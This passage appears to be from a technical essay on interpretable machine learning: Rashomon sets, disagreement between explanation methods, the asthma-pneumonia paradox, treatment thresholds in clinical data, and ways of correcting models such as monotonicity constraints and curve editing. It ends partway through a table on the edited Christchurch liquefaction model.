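A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. The result for the whole set is the range from the smallest to the largest value. Suppose income and spending are so closely related that either predicts default equally well. One good model might ignore income and have a value of 1, while another relies on it and has a value of 2, so the importance of income is between 1 and 2.

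*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) explains that a feature matters in every good model if the lower end of its importance range is high, and in none of them if the upper end is low. Fisher and colleagues used this range to study COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the program, so they looked at models that closely predicted its scores, and concluded that race, sex and features that stand in for them were probably not the dominant factors. The conclusion depends on their assumption that at least one of these models relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did.

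The same approach works for a domain regularity. Instead of calculating importance, the bank can measure how much each good model violates the rule that risk never rises with income.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| No good model violates the rule | The data support the rule, or the type of model can't violate it |
| Some do and some don't | The data don't settle the question |
| All of them do | The violation comes from the data or from a limit of the model class |

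In the middle case, the bank can pick a model that follows the rule and lose at most ε in accuracy on the data it has, but it can't claim that the data proved the rule. Even if 60 of 100 good models follow the rule, it doesn't have a 60% chance of being true, because the count depends on how the bank searched for models. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) builds a set of good models from several model types, and in one comparison the set contained 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks and 33 single trees. A different search could have produced a different mixture.

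The choice of model class can also change the answer. In the same paper, a feature about prior offences had an importance near zero or near one in most models in a set of only decision trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many models in the mixed set. If the bank considers only linear models, none of them can have a jump at €50,000, so their agreement is not evidence for or against one.

The accuracy threshold for including models in the comparison can also affect whether a pattern appears repeatable. In the freight study, the random forest was 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the linear model and the neural networks. With a tolerance of one point, only the two tree ensembles would remain, and much of the disagreement over destinations might disappear.

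### Importance as a distribution

The range of a feature's importance across good models can change from sample to sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 resamples from a simulated data set of 124 cases and found all the good decision trees for each one. The number of good trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. On a scale where zero means unimportant, one feature's range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst who had only the first resample would conclude that a good model can do without the feature, while one who had only the second would conclude that every good model needs it.

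Their solution combines both sources of variation. They draw many resamples, find the good models for each, calculate the feature's importance in every good model, and then average the results over the resamples:

RID(k) = average over resamples of (good models with importance ≤ k) / (all good models)

Suppose one resample has four good models, three of which give income an importance of at most 0.1, and another has ten, one of which does. The shares are 75% and 10%, and RID(0.1) is their average, 42.5%. Each resample counts equally, however many good models it has. Calculating RID(k) for every threshold k gives a distribution, which shows where most of the importance values lie as well as their extremes.

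The method requires finding all the good models, which is possible for only a few model classes. Small decision trees are one of them, but earlier programs required analysts to first convert continuous features such as income into yes-or-no questions. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes the first exact method that uses the order of the original values. For large neural networks, nobody can list all the good models, so analysts have to use a sample.

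A distribution can also have two peaks. If half the good models use only income and the other half use only spending, averaging makes both features look moderately important, even though no model uses both. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) therefore recommends checking whether the explanations cluster around a single one before summarising them as an average with an error bar. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) plots the importance of all features together, with one point per model. In the example, the points would form two groups, which would not be visible if income and spending were plotted separately.

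### When explanation methods disagree

Even explanations of a single model can conflict. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had run into this problem. They then compared six explanation methods on several data sets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The methods agreed better on which features were in the top five, but the data had only seven features, so two random top-five lists would share 71% of their features on average.

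In a separate survey, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions. This is often true. In the freight study, for a shipment of test kits to Nigeria, SHAP gave the quantity a positive value for most models, while LIME gave it a negative one. Both could be right, because SHAP compared the quantity with those of other shipments, and LIME estimated the effect of increasing it slightly.

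Some disagreements between the two methods are errors, so an analyst should first rule out sampling noise and make sure that both methods use the same reference population and scale. How to handle any remaining disagreement depends on why the analyst wanted an explanation.

- **Average** only repeated runs of the same method, where the differences are random. The average of the SHAP and LIME values for the shipment might be near zero, which would wrongly suggest that quantity doesn't matter.
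- **Choose** when the question favours one method. For "does risk rise with income?", neither SHAP nor LIME is as good as changing the income and rerunning the model. The choice belongs in the written plan.
- **Report both** when the question doesn't decide between them, along with the settings of each.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that their explanations agree more. This may make a model easier to explain, but the agreement then results from the training and is no longer an independent check.

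Agreement between methods doesn't mean that a pattern is true. O'Reilly's *Testing machine learning explanation techniques*, an older guide for practitioners, trained a model on simulated data in which only four features affected the label. For one case, three explanation methods all gave weight to a fifth feature that was pure noise. Most likely, the model had learned to use the noise, so the methods were right about the model.

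### Another site or period

A pattern can pass every test on one bank's records and still fail at another bank. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of transfer in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*. They trained models on 5,396 matches from Europe's top five leagues to predict goal difference from 17 event counts, such as passes, tackles and saves. They then applied the models, without retraining, to 17 matches played by a university team in Taiwan.

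They explained the predictions with SHAP and a counterfactual impact score (CIS). CIS measures how much the prediction changes when one count is moved to a level one standard deviation better than the elite average. A count already past that level is left unchanged. The table gives average rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Model | Elite matches | University matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, different training seeds | Random forest | 0.990 | 0.988 |
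| SHAP, different training seeds | Neural network | 0.909 | 0.231 |
| SHAP and CIS | Random forest | 0.932 | 0.420 |
| SHAP and CIS | Neural network | 0.826 | 0.323 |

The neural network's explanations became unstable on university matches. This may be because networks trained with different seeds can behave very differently outside the range of their training data, while a forest's predictions level off there. The forest's SHAP rankings remained almost perfectly repeatable, but they no longer agreed well with CIS. Their correlation of 0.42 over 17 features isn't statistically distinguishable from no relationship.

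Some features also changed rank. Saves rose from eighth to second in the neural network's SHAP ranking, and touches of the ball rose from fifth to second in the forest's CIS ranking. Tsai and colleagues suggest that different factors may decide university matches, but they acknowledge that the small sample, the single team and differences in how people recorded events could also explain the results.

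The experiment can't confirm that suggestion because the models weren't trained on university results. SHAP values depend on how far a team's counts are from the elite reference, so a count can rise in the ranking just because the university team's numbers are unusual. The study also doesn't report how well the models predicted the university matches. If the predictions were poor, the explanations would describe the models' mistakes.

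A better test of transfer uses outcomes from the new site. The bank could check whether default rates fall with income at another bank, then train a new model on that bank's data and compare its income curve with the original. To test for change over time, it could repeat both steps with loans from a later year. If the pattern disappears, the bank should check whether the other site has enough cases to detect it, because a real effect could easily go unnoticed with 17 matches.

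### Bias that every sample shares

None of these tests can detect an error that is the same in every sample. Suppose the bank lends to people with low incomes only if they have a guarantor, but doesn't record guarantors. Low-income borrowers might then default 5% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else, and every accurate model would associate low income with lower risk. New seeds, resamples and explanation methods would reproduce the pattern. Data from another branch with the same lending policy would too, just as data from another hospital that sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care would reproduce the asthma pattern.

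More data wouldn't help, because even 100,000 low-income borrowers would only give the bank a very precise estimate of the default rate among people with guarantors, with a 95% interval of about 4.9% to 5.1%. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) tries to allow for unrecorded variables by reporting a range of importance across a wider set of models, but the bank couldn't learn from that range that the missing variable is a guarantor. It could find that out by asking its loan officers, or by comparing its records with those of a bank that lends to low-income applicants without guarantors.

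## When a model contradicts what is known, which of them is wrong?

A pattern can persist across new seeds, samples and explanation methods and still contradict what specialists expect. The model may be wrong, or the specialists may be, and sometimes both are right about different situations. Caruana and colleagues listed overfitting, correlation or interaction with other variables, and real events such as retirement as possible causes of the small jumps in their age curve, but had no way to choose among them. Choosing is easier if the analyst first works out what evidence each cause would produce.

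| Possible cause | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| The explanation is faulty | Changing the feature and rerunning the model gives a different picture |
| Chance in sparse data | Few cases support the pattern, and it disappears in new data |
| A missing or correlated feature | The pattern shrinks or reverses among cases that are alike in the other feature |
| A recording fault | The original files differ from the data table |
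| Past decisions changed the outcomes | People treated these cases differently, and the pattern weakens among cases with the same treatment |
| The expectation is wrong | The pattern survives all these checks and reappears in data that the specialists' own judgement didn't shape |

The first two checks take little effort. For the Christchurch model, counting the sites was enough to cast doubt on its predictions far from a free face.

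Errors in recording the data are harder to notice because every resample contains them. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* describes 18,715 apparent pneumonia cases from the late 1990s, sorted by an established severity scale. Patients in the healthiest class died at almost twice the rate of those in the next class. A manual review showed that many of the patients had never had pneumonia, and that many in the healthiest class were seriously ill. Staff had spent little time documenting the symptoms of patients who died in the emergency department, so these patients' records looked like those of healthy people who had died.

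### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project in Pittsburgh tried to lower the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients who could safely stay at home. In *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) worked on models made of readable rules. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352.

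On one of the project's data sets, the rule learner found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the doctors about this at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was real and probably due to fast admission and intensive care.

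The most accurate model was a neural network. Its AUC on one data set was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, although on another the gap was only about 0.02. Nobody could interpret the network, but the researchers assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to fix that problem, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients or without the asthma feature, but they worried that it might have learned other patterns of the same kind. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home.

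The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see that weight and change it. The model was less accurate, however, and lower accuracy can harm patients too. Cooper and colleagues (2005) argued in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* that it was important to look for models with the highest possible predictive performance.

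Twenty years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of its data sets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model's AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Besides asthma, the model gave negative scores to chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) later quantified these effects in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. The odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease.

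The fear that the old network had learned other hidden patterns was therefore reasonable. Whether it had is still a guess, because the evidence comes from other models trained on the same kind of data.

### Removing the asthma term

An analyst can repair the additive model simply by deleting the asthma graph. Patients who are otherwise alike then get the same score whether or not they have asthma. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk for a patient without asthma. If it lowers the odds by 20% for asthma, it predicts an 8.2% risk for an otherwise identical patient who has it. Deleting the graph raises that prediction to 10%.

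Deleting the asthma column before training is less reliable than editing the asthma term afterwards. The model could still partly recognise asthmatic patients from features such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, and the misleadingly low risk would then appear in the graphs for those features, where it is harder to spot. *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) therefore recommends keeping suspect features during training and editing their terms afterwards.

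Even a score of zero is probably too low, because the doctors believed that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could redraw the graph with a positive score, but the expert can't determine from the data how high it should be.

### Right for an insurer, dangerous for triage

The asthma pattern is a correct description of what happened to patients under the care they received. In a simplified form, the recorded risk is

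recorded risk = t × r1 + (1 − t) × r0

where t is the share of patients who get intensive treatment, r1 is the risk of death with that treatment and r0 is the risk without it. Some made-up numbers show how the order of two groups can reverse.

| | Treated intensively | Risk with treatment | Risk without it | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 95% | 7% | 30% | 8.2% |
| No asthma | 40% | 8% | 13% | 11.0% |

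An insurer that wants to forecast deaths or costs needs the last column. The asthma feature makes the forecast more accurate as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatic patients the same way.

A doctor deciding who needs treatment wants to know each patient's risk without it. By that measure, asthmatic patients are in much more danger than the others, yet the model ranks them as safer. If the hospital followed the model and stopped treating them intensively, their risk would rise from about 8% to 30%. Testing the model on held-out patients wouldn't reveal the danger, because those patients also received the usual care.

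Deciding whether to send someone home also requires knowing the risk at home. Lengerich and colleagues describe the data as records of inpatients at 78 US hospitals, so the data include nobody whom a doctor sent home at the start. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gives a similar example. If a hospital gives aspirin every day to every patient with a certain heart disease, nobody can learn from its records what would happen without the aspirin.

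### How well supported is the intensive-care explanation?

People often state the explanation as fact, as Caruana and colleagues did in 2015. In Caruana's 2017 account, the doctors were less certain and also suggested that people with asthma notice breathing problems sooner and get to hospital earlier. None of the 46 features records treatment, so the additive model can't distinguish between these explanations.

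If intensive care fully explained asthma's apparent benefit, that benefit should disappear among patients who all received intensive care. But *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that, among patients with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had a 35% lower death rate over 28 days than those without asthma, after adjustment for other risk factors. Those having an acute asthma attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care, with a very wide confidence interval (1.35 to 11.97). A single yes-or-no asthma feature would combine these two groups.

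Sepsis is a different illness from pneumonia, and earlier arrival could still explain the lower death rate. But the result weakens the assumption that intensive care explains everything. The pattern also appears in Covid-19. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, which combines studies from Spain, found 22% lower odds of death among patients with asthma, and 27% lower odds among hospitalised patients only. Better care, asthma medicines or some biological difference could also explain this result.

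Another test is to predict a different outcome. VentureBeat's *When AI flags the ruler, not the tumor* quotes the suggestion that asthmatic patients would look like "high-risk survivors" if the model also predicted costs or days in hospital. If asthmatic patients were healthier, their stays should be short and cheap. Long, expensive stays with few deaths would fit the treatment explanation much better.

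### Jumps and reversals at round numbers

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number, and if the treatment works, that decision should visibly affect the recorded risk. Lengerich and colleagues simulated several kinds of treatment benefit, combined with either strict or loose use of a threshold. A made-up example illustrates the two effects they look for. It uses creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, with a treatment threshold of 3.5 mg/dL.

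| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Recorded, strict threshold | Share treated, loose threshold | Recorded, loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| 4 | 30% | 15% | 15% | 60% | 21% |
| 5 | 40% | 15% | 15% | 100% | 15% |

The recorded risk drops suddenly at 3.5 with a strict threshold, and rises to a peak and then falls with a loose one. In both cases the sickest patients look safer than moderately sick ones. The table also shows that treating everyone at a level of 3 would lower their risk from 20% to 15%.

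To find such marks in real data, the researchers trained an Explainable Boosting Machine and retrained it on 100 resamples to get confidence intervals. They then ran two tests on its curves.

The test for jumps replaces the curve near a possible threshold with a straight line and compares how well the two versions fit the recorded outcomes:

T = log P(outcomes | curve with the jump) − log P(outcomes | curve with the line)

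Suppose 20 of 100 patients just below a threshold die, and 10 of 100 just above it. The curve with the jump gives the two groups risks of 20% and 10%, while the line might give 17.5% and 12.5%. T is then about 0.5, so the outcomes are 1.7 times as likely under the curve with the jump as under the line. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, T is about 5.1, and the outcomes are about 170 times as likely.

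The test for reversals finds the points where the curve switches between rising and falling. (The printed formula for the slope subtracts an extra 1, which would make nearly every slope negative. This is probably a misprinted subscript.) The researchers count only peaks, because a dip usually marks a healthy range, as with body temperature, where both high and low values are dangerous.

These tests have limits. A yes-or-no feature such as asthma has no curve to search, so someone still has to know which sign its effect should have. The comparison may also favour jumps, because boosting fits the curve to the outcomes but the straight line isn't fitted to them. Searching every point on every curve will turn up some jumps by chance, so a jump at a threshold that doctors are known to use deserves more weight than one at an arbitrary value.

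In the pneumonia data, the risk of death rose sharply when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. It also rose quickly as blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, went from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stayed flat up to 80. This pattern was stronger in men, which Lengerich and colleagues interpret as stricter use of thresholds for men. Creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney failure, was associated with better survival.

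The researchers then compared three releases of MIMIC, a database of intensive-care patients at one hospital, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays.

| Feature | Pattern | From the oldest release to the newest | Treatment records in the newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then flat up to 100 | Much weaker | – |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Smoother, but the rise at 80 remains | – |
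| Sodium | Risk falls above 150 mEq/L | Present in all three | More water and electrolyte replacement |
| Creatinine | Risk peaks at 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls | Stronger in the newest | More continuous kidney replacement therapy from 3 mg/dL, and again from 6 |

The sodium result is particularly strange because patients above 155 mEq/L had a lower risk than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range of 135 to 145. An accurate model trained on these records would predict a lower risk for a severe excess of sodium than for a moderate one, and could direct treatment away from the patients who need it most.

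Lengerich and colleagues say the comparison covers three decades, although they date the oldest release to the early 2000s and the newest to the 2010s. The middle release also includes patients from the oldest, so finding a pattern in both is weaker confirmation than finding it in two separate groups. The researchers attribute the flatter urea nitrogen curve mainly to better treatment, but a change in the other features could also flatten it. They kept any feature available in at least two of the releases, so the models may have had different inputs.

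The treatment records are the best evidence in the study because they could have contradicted the explanation. If doctors had treated patients with sodium levels of 140 and 160 the same way, treatment could hardly explain the difference in risk. The records show that treatment changes roughly where risk does, but not that treatment caused the change in risk.

The fit for creatinine is also imperfect, since kidney replacement therapy becomes much more common at 3 mg/dL and the highest risk lies just above that level. Another possible explanation is that many patients with very high creatinine have had kidney failure for years and are used to dialysis, while a moderately high level more often signals sudden damage. Comparing patients with and without long-standing kidney disease would help separate the two explanations. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies, which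 follow new patients, could establish the causes.

The suggestion to treat more patients with moderately high creatinine needs the same caution. The therapy might help only the sickest patients, and the paper's own simulation allows for treatment that does harm when started too early.

### Explanations that would fit any result

Many clinical papers find a "paradoxical" predictor and offer an explanation without testing it. In *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease*, Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten (2026) studied records that represent 88,875 hospital stays, 4.7% of which ended in death. In their regression, difficulty swallowing was associated with 43% lower odds of death, although it is a known danger for people with dementia. They suggest that diagnosing the difficulty may make staff more vigilant, for example about food entering the lungs.

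This is plausible, but the data could support other explanations equally well. The regression also adjusts for malnutrition and pneumonia from inhaled food. If difficulty swallowing kills mainly through these two conditions, adjusting for them removes most of its estimated harm. Staff may also need time to diagnose difficulty swallowing, so patients who die on the first day may never get the diagnosis. An analyst could test the first explanation by leaving the two conditions out of the regression, and the second by comparing only patients who survived their first few days. If vigilance is the reason, the benefit should be largest in hospitals that respond to the diagnosis with swallowing therapy and changes in diet.

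Alkam and colleagues also see a conflict between their models, because difficulty swallowing ranks high in the SHAP analysis of XGBoost. But that ranking does not show the direction of each effect, so it is not evidence of a conflict.

Explanations based on care can account for either higher or lower odds. Alkam and colleagues attribute the lower odds for difficulty swallowing and anaemia to closer attention, and the higher odds for elective admissions and transfers to sicker patients and more complex care. The same two explanations would also have fit the opposite results.

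Sometimes there may be no medical paradox to explain, because the patient data agree with what is known even though the model does not. Xu, Chen and Zheng (2022), in *Acinetobacter baumannii complex-caused bloodstream infection in ICU during a 12-year period*, trained XGBoost on 188 patients, 53 of whom died within 48 hours. In the SHAP analysis, higher blood urea nitrogen appeared protective. Xu and colleagues point out that stress, nutrition and bleeding affect blood urea nitrogen, as does kidney function. In their table, however, patients who died had an average level of 16.5 mmol/L, compared with 10.8 for the others.

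The model also included creatinine and two severity scores that take creatinine into account. These features probably accounted for most of the risk from failing kidneys, and with only 53 deaths, the sign of urea nitrogen's remaining effect could easily be due to chance. Retraining without the overlapping features, and then on resampled patients, would test this in a few minutes. The paper also reports a 322% risk of a poor outcome for one patient, which is probably a log-odds score of 3.22, or a probability of 96%.

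### When the expectation is wrong

Specialists can also be wrong, and a model can sometimes show it. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues studied why Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists. A common view was that the extra pain came from factors outside the knee, such as stress. They trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain directly from the X-ray. The radiologists' standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's prediction accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grade left out.

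The choice of label made this finding possible. If the researchers had trained the network to reproduce the radiologists' grades, it would have learned to overlook the same things, and perfect agreement would have looked like success. The result shows that the grade is incomplete, but it doesn't identify which details of the X-ray matter, so it doesn't show how to improve the grade.

The creatinine curve is a more ambiguous case. In APACHE II, a standard score for how ill an intensive-care patient is, risk rises steadily with creatinine. But in the newest MIMIC data, Lengerich and colleagues found that risk peaks at about 3.5 mg/dL and then falls. The score therefore seems wrong at the highest levels as a forecast of deaths under current care. However, the data don't show that severe kidney failure is harmless without treatment. A hospital that lowered the score for these patients and then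 used it to decide who gets kidney replacement therapy would repeat the asthma mistake.

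## How can the model be corrected, and at what cost?

When a pattern is unsafe to act on, someone has to change the data, the training or the finished model. These remedies come with different guarantees, and the unwanted pattern can remain after any of them.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | How the pattern can return |
|---|---|---|
| Collect or relabel data | Nothing about the model | The new data share the old fault |
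| Add the missing variable | Nothing, but the model can now separate the two effects | The new variable is poorly measured, so the old stand-in remains useful |
| Drop a feature | The model never sees that column | Correlated features carry the same information |
| Impose monotonicity in training | Changing that feature alone never moves the prediction the wrong way | An unconstrained feature takes over |
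| Penalise explanations in training | Nothing, but the model is less likely to rely on the feature | Through unmarked features, or between the training cases |
| Edit a curve | That curve has the chosen shape | Pair functions and correlated curves keep the pattern |

### Changing the data

Collecting more cases helps if a pattern is due to chance, but the new cases have to come from a process without the original fault. The bank that required guarantors from people with low incomes would have to lend to some of them without a guarantor and pay for the extra defaults.

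Relabelling helps if the labels are at fault. In the Christchurch data, Hsiao and colleagues count a site as having spread if the ground moved at least 0.3 m sideways, so a site that moved 0.29 m is labelled "no". Before editing the model, an engineer could look up how far the 19 shallow-groundwater sites in the "no" group moved. If most of them moved 0.2 m, the cut-off creates much of the pattern.

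A missing variable such as soil type could also make strong shaking look safe, as some made-up numbers show.

| | Share of sites on sand | Risk on sand | Risk on gravel | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate shaking | 80% | 50% | 1% | 40% |
| Strong shaking | 10% | 80% | 2% | 10% |

Stronger shaking raises the risk on both soils, but a model without soil type would learn that it lowers the risk from 40% to 10%. Adding soil type would remove this contradiction and probably make the model more accurate. If the soil records were poor, however, the model would still partly use shaking as a proxy for soil type, and some of the false pattern would remain.

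Dropping a feature is easier but often achieves little, because correlated features can stand in for it, as wheezing could for asthma.

### Monotonicity constraints

Programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM can enforce a direction as they grow each tree. If risk must never rise with income, the program rejects any split on income that would give the higher earners a higher score. It also limits the scores further down the tree, so that later splits can't reverse the order. Every tree then follows the rule, and so does their sum. The guarantee covers any two applicants who differ only in income, including combinations that nobody has tested. (Software can have bugs, so the income test is still worth running.)

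Real applicants rarely differ only in income. Suppose low-income borrowers default less often because they have guarantors who aren't recorded in the data, and the bank imposes the rule about income. The model could then learn that low rent means low risk, because people with low incomes tend to pay low rents. It would pass every test that changes only income and still underestimate the risk of low-income applicants.

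In the GitHub discussion *Monotone models*, an InterpretML developer reports seeing this problem in practice, with constrained models tending to reproduce the prohibited pattern through correlated features. InterpretML's documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* therefore recommends correcting the finished curve instead. The bank can check whether correlated features are offsetting the constraint by comparing average predictions for real low-income and high-income applicants, with and without it. If the gap between the groups hardly changes, another feature is probably producing the same effect.

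Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured what constraints cost on five public credit data sets. He trained XGBoost, LightGBM and a third program, CatBoost, with and without constraints, and defined the price as

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%

The table averages the results over the three programs. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so an increase means the probabilities got worse.

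| Data set | Training cases | Constrained features | Drop in AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

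The Lending Club result is the most relevant to new data, because the models learned from loans made between 2007 and 2015 and the test used 225,277 loans from 2017 and 2018. With LightGBM, the constraints caused no detectable change in AUC. With CatBoost, they improved the Brier score by 0.2% but lowered the AUC by 0.1%. A lender could therefore have guaranteed, for example, that a better credit score never raises the predicted risk, at practically no cost. (The uncertainty estimates come from resampling the test loans only. They leave out the variation from retraining, which could be larger than differences this small.)

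The constraints reduced performance only slightly, partly because of how Koklev chose them. He constrained a feature only if economic reasoning and earlier studies gave it a clear direction, and he checked that direction against the training data. He left features with mixed evidence unconstrained. The constraints therefore mostly smoothed small wiggles in curves that already went in the right direction, so the results are weak evidence of how much performance would drop where the data and the specialists disagree.

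Koklev came closer to that situation in a control experiment that reversed all the constraints, so that the rules contradicted the expected directions. XGBoost's average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. A large loss therefore suggests that a rule and the data conflict, though it doesn't show which is wrong. On the Polish data, the loss with the reversed rules was only 1.6 times the loss with the intended ones. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints are too many for a data set of that size. Some of the 41 rules may also be wrong for these companies, which he could check by constraining one feature at a time.

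### Penalties on explanations

Monotonicity is no help when the rule is that a feature shouldn't matter at all. For neural networks, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + λ Σi Σj (Aij × gij)²

Aij is 1 if a specialist has marked feature j as irrelevant for case i, and 0 otherwise. The slope gij shows how quickly the model's log-probabilities, added up over the possible answers, change with that feature. The larger λ is, the harder training pushes the marked slopes towards zero. (The full formula also has an ordinary penalty on large weights.)

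One test of the method used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% when it was trained and tested on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought the accuracy back to about the level without squares.

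The specialist only has to mark some of the cases. In a simpler experiment with coloured images, marking about 1,000 images (5% of the data) was enough to make the network switch to a different rule. When every training batch included marked images, 50 were enough.

The penalty doesn't guarantee that the network ignores a feature. If a feature is always 0 or 1 in the data, the prediction can be flat at both values and still jump between them. The network can also pick up the same pattern from unmarked features. If a specialist marked only half of each square, the network could still infer the digit from the other half. Ross and colleagues also tried a version without any marks, which repeatedly retrains the network and penalises whatever the earlier networks relied on most. One repetition restored accuracy on the digits, but by the last one, some networks were using the squares again.

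λ is also hard to choose. Developers usually pick the setting with the best accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this favours networks that use the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. If λ is far too high, the network does no better than guessing.

In 2020, Botty Dimanov and colleagues showed that a similar penalty can hide a problem without solving it. They modified trained models so that a sensitive feature appeared unimportant under several explanation methods, with little change in accuracy. A good explanation after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that the remedy worked. A better test is to run the model on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, such as the images with random shades.

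### Editing a finished model

An Explainable Boosting Machine stores each curve as a list of values, which an analyst can overwrite without retraining the model. The analyst can also delete a whole term, such as the asthma term, in one step. To correct a curve's direction, InterpretML uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never decreases, or never increases, depending on which direction is correct.

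Suppose the score is −0.4 for 21 sites with very shallow groundwater and +0.6 for 400 slightly deeper ones, although risk should never rise with depth. If each site counts equally, isotonic regression gives both groups the average:

(21 × −0.4 + 400 × 0.6) / 421 = 0.55

The dip disappears and the well-supported part of the curve hardly moves. However, InterpretML's function changes only one curve, not the pair functions. If the whole model has to be monotone in a feature, the documentation therefore advises leaving out all pair functions that involve it, which can reduce accuracy if the interactions are real.

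### The Christchurch model

Hsiao and colleagues edited both curves and pair functions. Their model predicts lateral spreading at the 7,291 sites from five features: groundwater depth, strength of shaking, elevation, slope and distance to the nearest river. It has a curve for each feature and a pair function for each of the ten pairs.

Besides the negative score for groundwater shallower than 0.7 m, they found a score of −0.7 for sites that combined groundwater shallower than 1.2 m with shaking above 0.51 g. Only 2 of the 35 training sites with that combination had spread. They edited the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance, and the three pair functions that connect them:

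1. They sampled each curve at 100 evenly spaced points and kept only those that agreed with domain knowledge. For groundwater, they discarded the points below 0.7 m and between 1.0 and 1.5 m.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve, f(x) = c/(1 + e^(−a(x−b))) + d, to the remaining points. It rises or falls throughout and levels off at both ends. It fitted distance badly, because the score peaks about 0.1 km from the river and then drops sharply, so they drew a step by hand.
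3. For each pair of features, they added the two new curves together and rescaled the sum to the range of the original pair function.
4. They divided each pair function into a 30 × 30 grid and replaced the cells where the old and new versions differed by more than 40% of the original range. For groundwater and shaking, this was about 12% of the cells.

The edits made the model less accurate on the test sites.

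| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Precision (share of "yes" predictions that were right) | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Recall (share of spreading sites that the model found) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Moving the decision threshold can't undo this loss, because the lower AUC means the edited model is worse at ranking sites by risk. Stronger shaking might also still lower the prediction after the edits. Hsiao and colleagues left the pair function for elevation and shaking, the most important term in the original model, unchanged, and they kept most of the cells in the pair function for groundwater and shaking.

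The editing method may have caused some of the damage. Where a new cell replaces an old one, the effects of both features count twice, once in their curves and again in the pair function. The pair function for distance and shaking became the most important term in the edited model, and its average size rose from 0.52 to 0.81. A gentler correction, such as isotonic regression, might have done less damage.

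Together, the edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. Sorting these 165 sites by the direction of the change shows how informative the original patterns were.

| Change in prediction | Sites | Sites that had spread |
|---|---|---|
| From "no" to "yes" | 113 | 35 (31%) |
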